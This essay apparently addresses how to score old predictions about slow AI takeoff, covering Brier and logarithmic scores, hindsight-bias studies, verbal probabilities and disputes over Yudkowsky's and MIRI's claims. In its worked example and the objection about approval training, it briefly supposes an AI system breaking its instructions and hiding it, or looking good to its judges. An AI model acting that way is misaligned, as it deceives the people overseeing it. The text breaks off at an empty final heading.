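# Scoring the strategic predictions of slow AI takeoff

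## Slow takeoff, the strategy built on it, and what makes a prediction scorable

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The term usually comes up in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as able as a person across a wide range of tasks, and of whatever more powerful systems follow it. Futurists have argued for years about whether takeoff will be slow or fast. Those who expect a slow one also tend to expect accidents that alarm people before any disaster, governments with time to act, and early, fairly harmless versions of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check against events, but they are hard to score fairly because hardly any of them came with a date, a probability or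 a test.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, measure takeoff from the first AI near human level to AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines slow as decades or centuries, moderate as months or years, and fast as minutes to days. A takeoff lasting five years is therefore slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom. AI Impacts, a research group that sets out Bostrom's categories, adds that the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred at all are generally ambiguous.

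Much of the later debate has been less about how long takeoff lasts than about what the world looks like just before AGI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds the real thing, and that this version would already transform the world. He also proposed a test based on how fast world output doubles. The fast view is that no such transformation comes first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, wrote in a reply to Christiano that he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. He was objecting to a description of the fast view in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3000%. A scorer is better off taking each side's forecast from its own advocates, since even careful opponents can get it wrong.

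"Slow" is also a poor word for what many people mean by it. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a median estimate of three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but still dangerous to ski down.

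The slow view, in the sense that matters for strategy, is that AI will transform the world over years, with very capable but weaker systems in wide use before the most powerful ones. The fast view is that the most powerful AI will arrive with little warning, before AI has had much effect on the economy.

### The strategy people drew from it

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well, because researchers would know better what kind of system they had to make safe and worry about AI would spread much more widely through society. They concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff where possible, but that today's safety research should focus on a fast one, because few other people would be around to help in that case.

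By 2022 some alignment researchers had worked out a fuller version. In a fast-takeoff world, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about extinction will do most of the research on it and can treat it like an ordinary technical field. In a slow-takeoff world, AI is already a very big deal before AGI exists. Many aspects of the alignment problem appear as faults in commercial systems that don't threaten anyone's survival, and industry assigns many people to fix them because it wants working products. The people worried about extinction should therefore try to predict which parts of the problem industry will neglect. For instance, using one AI system to help evaluate another's answers is such an obvious idea that companies will probably do the simple version unprompted. Choosing a research project then requires a sociological forecast of what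 will be obvious to whom, and when.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more later. If that is right, building AGI sooner may be reasonable, but it would be a bad mistake if the extra time during takeoff were wasted.

One can accept slow takeoff and still reject these conclusions. Developers, one objection runs, train their systems until the visible faults go away, and training on human approval rewards a system for looking good to the person judging it. Customers complain about what they notice, companies fix what customers complain about, and the unnoticed faults stay. Takeover risk might then look no more obvious at the end of a ten-year takeoff than at the start. The usual answer is that people do notice, much as they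 noticed that social media feeds were chasing clicks, and that small disasters will teach the rest. A second objection is about habit: each year in which more capable AI causes no catastrophe may persuade people that the worriers were alarmists. Evidence that takeoff is slow is therefore not yet evidence for the strategic expectations, and they need scoring separately. There are three main ones:

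- There will be warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming AI events short of catastrophe that make people more cautious (authors differ on how much harm it takes).
- Governments will have time to respond.
- Alignment problems will show up early, in weaker systems, where people can see them and work on them.

As usually stated, none of these predictions has a date, a threshold or a probability. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, writes in its textbook that slow takeoff "gives time for coordination between different actors and institutions", which leaves open when that time starts and what it is enough to agree on. Cotton-Barratt and Ord come closest to a threshold. They picture public support for safety work at or above the level of support for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before, but they give no year and offer this only as something easy to imagine.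 Two honest readers could look at the same decade and disagree about whether any of these things had happened.

### The four parts of a scorable prediction

Forecasting tournaments have solved a version of this problem, at least for geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran contests in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Their 2019 paper, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, gives a typical question: will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016? Commoncog, a blog about business skills, lists the team's rules for a forecast. The first requires an unambiguous yes-or-no statement, and the blog gives "Tesla is doomed" as an example that fails this test.

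A scorable prediction has an event, a deadline, a probability and, if the author intends one, a condition. The event needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether it happened, clear enough that two strangers who disagree about AI would apply it the same way. Without a deadline, the prediction can come true but can never fail. Without a probability, it can't be scored, because "likely" might mean 55% or 95%. A condition is something that must happen first for the prediction to apply. If it never happens, the prediction is void and its author gets neither credit nor blame.

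The third expectation shows what the repair involves. Start from the sentence "Alignment problems will show up early, in weaker systems."

In the prediction that alignment problems will show up in weaker systems, "alignment problems" could mean anything from a chatbot flattering its users to a system resisting being switched off. The scorer has to choose one, such as a system breaking its instructions and hiding it. A problem "shows up" only if someone observes it, and evidence published by the developer itself is hard to dispute. We can't yet tell which systems are "weaker" than one that doesn't exist, so "in public use" has to replace that term. The prediction then becomes "The developer of an AI system in public use will publish evidence that the system, in ordinary use, broke its instructions and hid the fact."

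Next, the deadline. The original has one of a sort, "early", meaning before systems become dangerous, but no calendar contains that date. Suppose the author writes in 2022 and allows until the end of 2027. Asked for a number, the author gives 80%. Finally, the claim was about worlds in which takeoff is slow, so it needs a condition that tracks AI becoming important gradually. The result (every figure in it invented for the example) reads:

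"If companies' worldwide revenue from AI products exceeds $50 billion in some year before 2028, there is an 80% chance that by 31 December 2027 the developer of an AI system in public use will have published evidence that the system, in ordinary use, broke its instructions and hid the fact."

Anyone can score the rewritten claim, but it is narrower than the original. The original referred to alignment problems in the plural, whereas one documented case is enough to satisfy the new version. The original also predicted that weak systems would fail before strong ones, and a calendar date cannot express that order. If AI progress stalled until 2035, the rewritten claim could fail while the original remained sound. Silence from developers would count as the absence of a problem, an inference that the objection about hidden faults rejects. The rewritten claim also omits the original's main point,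 that industry would see these failures and learn from them. A scorer could restore some of this, though probably not all, by writing five or six questions instead of one.

Christiano's output test has the same difficulty. It is precise enough to check, yet *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transformative. That takeoff would count as fast under the test, which measures GDP.

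### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gave Assad a 40% chance of being ousted by the end of 2016 scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, because Assad stayed. Had he gone, the score would have been (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Mellers and colleagues report the same two scores, but the formula they print adds the squared errors for both outcomes, staying and going, which would double the scores to 0.32 and 0.72. Both conventions are in use, so anyone comparing two scorecards has to check which one each uses.

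The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better. The same forecaster gave 60% to Assad staying and scores −log₂ 0.6, about 0.74. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a gap of one bit between two forecasters means that one gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Suppose a believer in slow takeoff gives the rewritten claim 80%, a believer in fast takeoff gives it 40%, and it comes true. The scores are 0.32 and 1.32, so the slow view has gained one bit on the fast view. If both had said 80%, even a striking event would give us no reason to favor either view.

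Both scores are proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define these as rules under which forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules fail this test. The doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a rule that rewards a weather forecaster with a score equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, reporting that honestly gives her an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while claiming to be certain of sun gives her 0.70.

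The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence. If the true belief is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. The logarithmic score is harsher, because certainty about something that then fails to happen receives an infinite penalty. This matters for takeoff predictions because so many of them use a bare "will". Few of the people who made them were certain, but an improper rule would have rewarded them for writing "will" anyway.

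Proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters differently when neither is perfect. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them probabilities of 1% and 99%, while the other gave each 29%. The first has the better total Brier score, 0.98 to 1.01 (lower is better), but the second has the better total logarithmic score, 3.6 bits to 6.7. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreements as unavoidable. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one, and either is acceptable if the scorer chooses it before seeing the results.

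### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing the meaning of a prediction, or the criteria for its coming true, after seeing the outcome. Forecasters can do this to defend a prediction, and critics to discredit one, without being dishonest.

The most common way to change a prediction after the fact is probably to widen the event. If no developer publishes evidence of concealment but a chatbot insults some customers, the person who made the claim above might say it was always about this kind of thing. A critic can instead narrow the event. If a developer does publish such evidence, the critic might reply that the system was merely confused and that this isn't a real alignment problem. Extending the deadline is easier to spot. "By 2027" becomes "in the 2020s" and then "before AGI". Almost any event becomes more probable with more time, so an 80% forecast that was bold for five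 years may be cautious for fifteen.

Conditions added later are harder to judge. Suppose a predicted event fails to occur, and the author explains that the claim held only if companies were open about their failures. The author may have assumed this from the start, since many predictions depend on conditions that seemed too obvious to write down. A scorer who ignores every unwritten condition will sometimes unfairly mark a reasonable person wrong. But a condition first stated after the failure protects the claim whether or not the author originally had it in mind, and readers cannot tell whether they did.

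Forecasters can still change their minds. In the IARPA tournaments, volunteers could revise their probabilities as often as they liked, and how often they did so was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. But the old probability still counts toward the score for the days it stood.

The last way is to change which predictions count without altering any of them. Suppose a writer made ten claims at 80% and five came true. The average Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. If the writer then publishes a retrospective that covers only the five successes and one of the failures, the average over those six is 0.14.

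## How knowing the outcome distorts the grading

People can unintentionally change the standard they use to grade an old forecast, because learning the outcome changes what they think the forecast said. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they think it was more predictable than it was, and they misremember their own earlier forecasts. Forecasting tournaments are partly protected because they record every probability, but most essays about takeoff don't give any.

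### The experiments

The standard experiment comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, which he chose because it was unfamiliar. One group estimated the probabilities of four endings: British victory, Gurkha victory, and stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. Three of those sentences were false, but the readers had no way of knowing that.

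In Fischhoff's experiment, readers who saw no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two therapy cases. Across the four cases, readers rated the reported ending likelier in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Each case had four possible endings, so the average probability without hindsight was 25%. A grader with the typical bias would therefore give a claim about 36% where a reader at the time would have given it 25%, which adds about half a bit to the claim's score. Over ten independent claims, this comes to about five bits, enough to make one of two equally good forecasters look some thirty times more credible than the other.

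Fischhoff then told new readers the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The bias was still 9.2 points. He asked others to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered, which is close to what the grader of an old prediction does, and their bias was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed reliably from the original 10.8.

These readers had no earlier forecast of their own to remember, but the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) did. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their numbers and mark which results they believed had occurred. About two-thirds of the students misremembered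 their numbers mostly in the direction of the outcome. For events they believed had happened, three-quarters of the students did so, and the share was higher after three to six months (84%) than after two weeks (67%).

The effects were also large. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event 20% and then saw it happen remembered having said about 61%. Scoring the remembered forecast instead of the original would improve the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.15. Noisy memory explains some of this, because vague recollections drift toward the usual value, and most events that happened had started with higher probabilities. But recollections drifted toward a different value for events that had happened than for events that had not.

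The effect was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened, with only 57% erring in the expected direction. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice when something fails to happen. The slow view of takeoff predicts visible events on the way to powerful AI, while the fast view mostly predicts their absence. If Fischhoff and Beyth are right, a scorer is probably more likely to inflate the slow view's successes than the fast view's.

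A handful of experiments on students from the 1970s is limited evidence for hindsight bias, and attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but two attempts failed, including a preregistered one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The wider literature gives the effect stronger support. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small,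 but its correlation of 0.17 converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the later estimate. Both estimates may be a little high, since journals prefer positive findings and 83 of the 95 studies in the later review were published.

Guilbault and colleagues found a larger hindsight bias for almanac questions than for real events or case histories, and for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Old AI claims concern real events, so a scorer should perhaps expect a bias somewhat below the average. The scorer's expertise is a poor reason to expect a smaller bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task changed the size of the bias, but the later review by Guilbault and colleagues, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

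### Three effects and the steps they damage

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into memory distortion (misremembering one's own forecast), inevitability (thinking that the outcome was bound to happen) and foreseeability (thinking that one could have predicted it). They admit that evidence for separating the three is still limited, but the division is useful because each one distorts a different part of the scoring.

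If a scorer asks an author in 2023 what "likely" meant in a 2018 essay, the Nixon results suggest that even an honest author will remember too high a probability for predictions that came true. Friends and critics who remember the essay have the same problem, and they also remember the conversation around it, which may have been bolder or more cautious than the text.

Seeing an event as inevitable makes it harder to compare rival views. To say that an event favors slow takeoff, a scorer has to judge how probable the slow and fast views each made it beforehand. Once the event seems bound to have happened, it is easy to conclude that both views implied it, so it favors neither. According to Roese and Vohs, a good causal story strengthens this sense of inevitability. The recent history of AI has a very good one, in which companies bought more computing power, the models improved, and customers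 arrived. People have told that story so often that it takes some effort to remember that anyone doubted it.

Beliefs about who could have foreseen an outcome matter after the scores are known, when people decide whom to trust next time. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which participants watched a video about a couple, guessed which of the two had had an affair, and then learned whether they were right. Those who had made this one correct guess later rated themselves better at understanding people in general. Roese and Vohs also report that people tend to deny that an outcome was foreseeable when they were in control of what went wrong, and to claim that it was when they were bystanders. We can therefore expect a developer whose chatbot misbehaves to say that nobody could have seen it coming, and a commentator to say that he always knew.

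### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) showed people general-knowledge questions with the right answer circled and asked what probability they would have given that answer without the circle. They claimed 62% on average, while people who had not seen the answers gave 53%. A group urged to work as hard as possible also claimed 62%, and a group told about the bias, with a worked example and advice on how to avoid it, claimed 63%. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Hindsight bias* describes a study by Kamin and Rachlinski in which mock jurors judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Among those who knew the flood had happened, 57% found negligence, compared with 56% of those who were also told to avoid hindsight bias.

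Writing a forecast down helps only if somebody goes back and reads it. The students in the Nixon study had all written numbers on a questionnaire, but Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that this protected their memories, since people who had never made a forecast and had to imagine one after the trips showed much the same bias. If a scorer uses a recorded probability, memory distortion doesn't affect the score. A forecast recorded in words is a weaker safeguard, because someone who knows the outcome still has to decide what the words meant.

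Among the mental exercises, imagining the opposite outcome has the best support. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those who also had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less bias, though by Roese and Vohs's account it did not disappear. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth reason why things could have gone differently may conclude that they couldn't have.

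A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not get smaller effects than other studies. Roese and Vohs, however, call imagining the opposite outcome consistently effective. Both could be right if the meta-analysis grouped this exercise with simply telling people to avoid the bias, which is known not to work, but it would be unwise to expect too much of the exercise.

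The cleanest way to grade a prediction is to split the work between two people. One reads the old text without knowing what happened and writes down the probability and the resolution criterion. The other decides whether the event occurred without knowing who predicted it or how confidently. Hindsight experiments directly estimate the benefit of keeping the first person ignorant of the outcome, because they measure the gap between readers who know it and readers who don't. That gap was around 10 points in Fischhoff's studies. Lehner and colleagues have compared readings of forecasts made before and after the events. None of the studies above measured the benefit of hiding the forecast from the second person. Doing so should mainly guard against partisanship, because that person already knows how things turned out.

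For AI, it is hard to find scorers who don't know the outcome, since nearly every educated adult in 2023 knew about ChatGPT. A scorer can instead use replies, reviews and summaries written by people who read the prediction before the event, which are valuable in the disputes below.

### Who predicted language models?

In May 2022, a LessWrong user called Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky in a post titled *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Metaculus forecasters had been gradually moving their dates for AGI earlier, and Yudkowsky had mocked them for not making the change years before, as a better reasoner would have. Jotto999 compared this to a market pundit who warns of trouble without saying when, then takes credit each time prices fall. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, a person needs numerical predictions that are on record in advance, clear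 enough for people to agree on whether they came true, and numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

I̶t̶ seems right about the credit.

Yudkowsky had worried publicly about powerful AI for about twenty years, and he may well have expected rapid progress when most Metaculus users did not. But "I was ahead of you" is a claim about probabilities at a past date, and he had given none that anyone could compare with theirs. He could easily have done so on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and earn points by correctly predicting that the crowd's date will move earlier. He also knew more about hindsight bias than most people, having written the 2007 post on it, but in Fischhoff's experiment the group that was told all about the bias did no better.

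None of this shows that Yudkowsky misremembered. Hindsight bias is a tendency in groups of people, and a scorer can't diagnose it in one person without that person's original numerical estimate. The same applies to his critics, some of whom are no doubt equally sure that they always expected AI to improve step by step.

The dispute over Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson raises the same problem. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might pull far ahead through better algorithms, while Hanson thought progress would depend on a great deal of accumulated content, spread over many firms. Yudkowsky has since said that events went further in his direction than his own position had. Language models fit his view because a simple method and a lot of computing power replaced decades of hand-built knowledge. They also fit Hanson's because they needed enormous quantities of human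 text and several companies built comparable models at about the same time. Since both sides can explain the outcome so easily, their explanations are weak evidence that either side expected it.

Imagining the opposite outcome helps correct for hindsight here. If larger models had stopped improving in 2021, people would easily have found a reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published one in March 2022, in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The public release of chatbots can be tested the same way. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker language model, for months because it worried about misuse. If companies had kept doing that, we could explain their caution as responsible behavior just as easily as we now explain the releases as a result of competition. A person who said before 2020 that weak systems would reach the public early, and so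 fail in public, deserves more credit than it now feels natural to give.

### What MIRI had claimed about human values

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published in October 2023 by the AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett, started a harder dispute. Barnett argued that writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had treated specifying human values as a large part of the alignment problem. By this he meant producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and rates it roughly as a sensible person would. He said GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, since anyone can ask it whether a plan is acceptable and usually get a reasonable answer. He concluded that this part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI ought to be somewhat more optimistic. He explicitly said he was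 not accusing MIRI of having predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand people, nor claiming that GPT-4 solved alignment.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting an AI system to want what people value, never about getting it to predict what people value. A system can know exactly what people value and pursue something else. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, defended the same reading. On this account, GPT-4's good answers are evidence about a problem that MIRI never thought was hard.

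The two sides disagreed about what the old prediction had been, not about a probability or what GPT-4 could do, and both were reading the prediction after the outcome. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* can be read in two ways. In it, someone asks a device that grants wishes literally to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. One can read this as saying that human wishes are too complicated for anyone to write down, which GPT-4 makes look doubtful. One can equally read it as being about how much a machine would have to care about. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay insisting on the second reading.

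Bensinger published a post titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013, so MIRI's side did not invent the distinction between knowing and caring after GPT-4 appeared. *The Value Learning Problem*, a mid-2010s paper by MIRI's Nate Soares, partly supports each side. Soares states that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, which is what Yudkowsky says MIRI always held. Soares also treats learning what to value from labeled examples as an open problem in need of early ideas, which gives Barnett some support.

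MIRI seems to me to have the better of the argument over what it claimed

 

about understanding. Barnett's narrower question survives, though: how hard did MIRI expect it to be, before anyone had built a superintelligence, to obtain a usable function that judges outcomes as people do? No text gives a number or a date, so there is nothing to score. Imagining the opposite still tells us something. Suppose GPT-4 had been hopeless at judging ordinary moral cases. If MIRI's supporters would have pointed to that as a sign of how hard alignment is, then its competence has to count at least a little the other way. If they would have shrugged, then they can fairly shrug now.

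### Which old claims people look up

Knowing the outcome also affects which claims a scorer lists in the first place. In the Gurkha experiment, Fischhoff asked readers to rate the relevance of each sentence of the account on a seven-point scale. One sentence said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who saw no ending rated it 4.3, those who had read of a British victory 5.8, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory 4.1, though the rest of the text was identical.

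Something similar probably happens with an archive of old blog posts, although the experiment did not test it. When a chatbot deceives a user, people search for whoever wrote about deceptive AI, but no event prompts them to search for writers who expected failures that never came. Suppose a hundred writers each made a different bold prediction in 2015, and each had a 5% chance of being right. Around five predictions would come true, and a search that starts from the events would find only the writers who made those five. These writers would have shown no skill, even if every quotation and date were accurate.

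A scorer who knows the outcome can skew the results through the choice of claims. Reading the quotations carefully doesn't fix this, and neither does having a written record, because the failed predictions are in the record too and can still be left out. The scorer has to choose the documents before choosing the claims, for instance by taking every essay on takeoff that a given forum published between two dates, or everything a given author wrote on the subject, and then extract every prediction in them, whether or not it now looks interesting. This is tedious, and most of the predictions will be too vague to score. It also limits the bias from the scorer's own sympathies, provided that the rule for choosing documents was not written with a favorite author in mind.

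## Putting numbers on forecasts written in vague words

A scorer who has gathered every takeoff forecast from a fixed set of documents still can't score most of them, because the Brier and logarithmic scores require numerical probabilities and most of the forecasts use words like "probably". Someone has to turn those words into numbers. Readers are a better choice than the author, because years of hindsight will have distorted the author's memory of what they meant.

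### What readers take "likely" to mean

Readers disagree a lot about what probability a word like "likely" stands for. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a study from the early 1980s by Beyth-Marom in which the numbers people gave for "likely" ran from 0.3 to 0.8. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) reports a range of 0.5 to 0.95 from a later study. If a forecaster calls an event likely and it happens, the Brier score is 0.49 when the scorer takes "likely" to mean 0.3 and 0.04 when the scorer takes it to mean 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.09 and 0.64.

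Average readings of probability words are steadier than individual ones. Vogel and colleagues pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and found that the average readings of 35 expressions were spread fairly evenly, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". In 1964 Sherman Kent proposed a scale for CIA officers on which "almost certain" meant about 93%. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* compares this with a 2019 internet survey, mostly of undergraduates, in which the median reading was 95%. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies Vogel and colleagues pooled differed by more than chance would explain.

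*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that an older synthesis of 20 studies found broad agreement on the numerical meaning of nearly all of 52 expressions, but not of "possible", and that later work has confirmed this exception. This makes essays about the future harder to score, because they rely heavily on "could" and "may", which also express possibility.

Authors can reduce misreadings by printing a number range beside each probability word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 people, using the US intelligence agencies' official scale. Readings matched the scale 32% of the time when people saw only the words and 66% when the text included the numbers. Adding ranges doesn't help with essays already written.

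### The inferred probability method

Lehner and colleagues designed their method for political forecasts such as one by Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis. In its forecast for 2006, Stratfor wrote that the Iranian nuclear crisis "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". "Likely" is vague, and so is "backing down", because a settlement in which every side claims victory may or may not count. Some forecasters defended such wording to the researchers. "Backing down" conveys that a government accepted less than it wanted, which a precise criterion might lose, and they thought a number would suggest precision they didn't have.

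The method has four steps:

1. Someone goes through the document with a fixed protocol and lists every future event in it, staying close to the original wording even where it is hopelessly vague.
2. Several readers get the list and the whole document. For each event they write down the probability that the document conveys, whatever they believe themselves. If the document has no time period, the researchers supply one. Readers may decline to answer, and the researchers average the answers they get.
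3. Other people, the raters, research whether each event occurred. They see only the list, put into the past tense, and never the document or the readers' numbers. They answer on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.
4. The researchers score the averages like any other probabilities.

One example is a declassified 2007 US intelligence estimate on the stability of Iraq. The events below cover 2007 to mid-2009.

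| Event | Readers' probabilities | Raters | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria provides a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists | 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence in Iraq | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | Yes, no | Not scored |

The Turkish example is the closest to what a scorer finds in essays on AI strategy. The estimate described Turkey only as "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, which is a claim about what a government wants. Readers had to guess from this how likely the elimination was, and the raters then disagreed about whether it had happened. In the second row, nobody had defined "major driver", and one rater's "no" settled the question because the other rater had no opinion.

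### The test on fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on 237 events from fourteen documents: nine Stratfor forecasts, three by the military publisher Jane's, and two declassified US intelligence estimates. For all but one event, a majority of readers gave a number. The three people who read everything agreed reasonably closely, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. But one reader's numbers averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62, a gap nearly as large as the hindsight effect in Fischhoff's experiments.

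Raters had more trouble deciding whether events had happened. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers could settle only 187 of the 237 events, and 115 of those 187 had happened. Lehner and colleagues calculated that raters who agree 79% of the time are each right about 88% of the time, and correcting the results for that error rate changed almost nothing. The correction assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of two people who follow AI through the same websites.

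The forecasts scored poorly on accuracy but well on calibration. The average gap between the inferred probability and the outcome was 0.356, while answering 0.5 to everything guarantees a gap of 0.5. Events that never happened had an average inferred probability of 0.517, slightly more likely than not. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped events by inferred probability and compared each group's probability with how often its events occurred. The average difference was 0.11. Of the 51 events that readers had put at about 0.9, 41 happened. In Tetlock's studies, where political experts gave numbers directly, the corresponding difference was roughly 0.15.

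The readers may already have known how some of the events turned out, since they read eleven of the documents after the forecast period had ended. To test whether this affected the numbers they assigned, Lehner and colleagues also had them read three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year. If it had, the older documents should have looked more accurate. Instead, the older Stratfor forecasts had a slightly higher average error than the 2011 ones (0.38 versus 0.31), and calibration was about equal.

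This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the comparison is between different forecasts about different years. The 2011 readings separated events that happened from events that didn't better, but that advantage came entirely from the document on Sudan, where readers gave fourteen events that never happened an average probability of 7.5%. In the other two documents, readers gave the events that happened no higher probabilities on average than those that didn't. Fischhoff's experiments are a much cleaner test because everyone read the same text, and they did find a bias. Lehner and colleagues don't claim that their result is general, and they recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

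### Why the errors looked large and the calibration good

Lehner and colleagues attribute the large errors to what authors choose to write about. Authors leave out forecasts with probabilities near 0 or 1, which would have tiny errors. For example, they don't bother to predict that Iran will still exist next year. They also describe the future through events they think likely, so they write that a government will probably fall but rarely list the governments that probably won't. As a result, 61% of the scored events had inferred probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9.

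If a perfectly calibrated author publishes only claims that deserve a probability of 75%, a quarter of them will fail and the average Brier score will be about 0.19. An equally calibrated author who publishes only claims that deserve 95% will score about 0.05. The gap reflects their choice of topics. Both authors would do equally well on a measure of calibration, since three-quarters of the first author's claims come true, as they should.

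Strategy essays show both habits strongly. Someone writing about slow takeoff in 2018 had no reason to include near-certain predictions, such as that computers would still run on electricity in 2023. The interesting claims were uncertain, and most predicted that something would happen. So a bad average error for an essay on takeoff is weak evidence about its author, and the error scores of two essays that discuss different events are weak evidence about which author to trust.

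Calibration has a different weakness because measuring it takes many claims. An author who makes ten independent claims at 80%, and is perfectly calibrated, will see six or fewer of them come true about one time in eight. Few essays on takeoff contain even ten claims that anyone could resolve. To compare sources despite this, Lehner and colleagues suggest writing one list of well-defined events and having readers infer what each document implies about all of them. Error scores then become meaningful, because every source is scored on the same events. For takeoff, readers would infer what a slow-takeoff essay and a fast-takeoff essay each imply about the same event, even if one of them barely mentions it.

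An AI scorer should also avoid absolute error, which Lehner and colleagues chose because it is easy to understand. They don't claim it is a proper scoring rule, and it rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects an absolute error of 0.42 if they say 70% but only 0.30 if they say 100%.

### Reports against a prediction market

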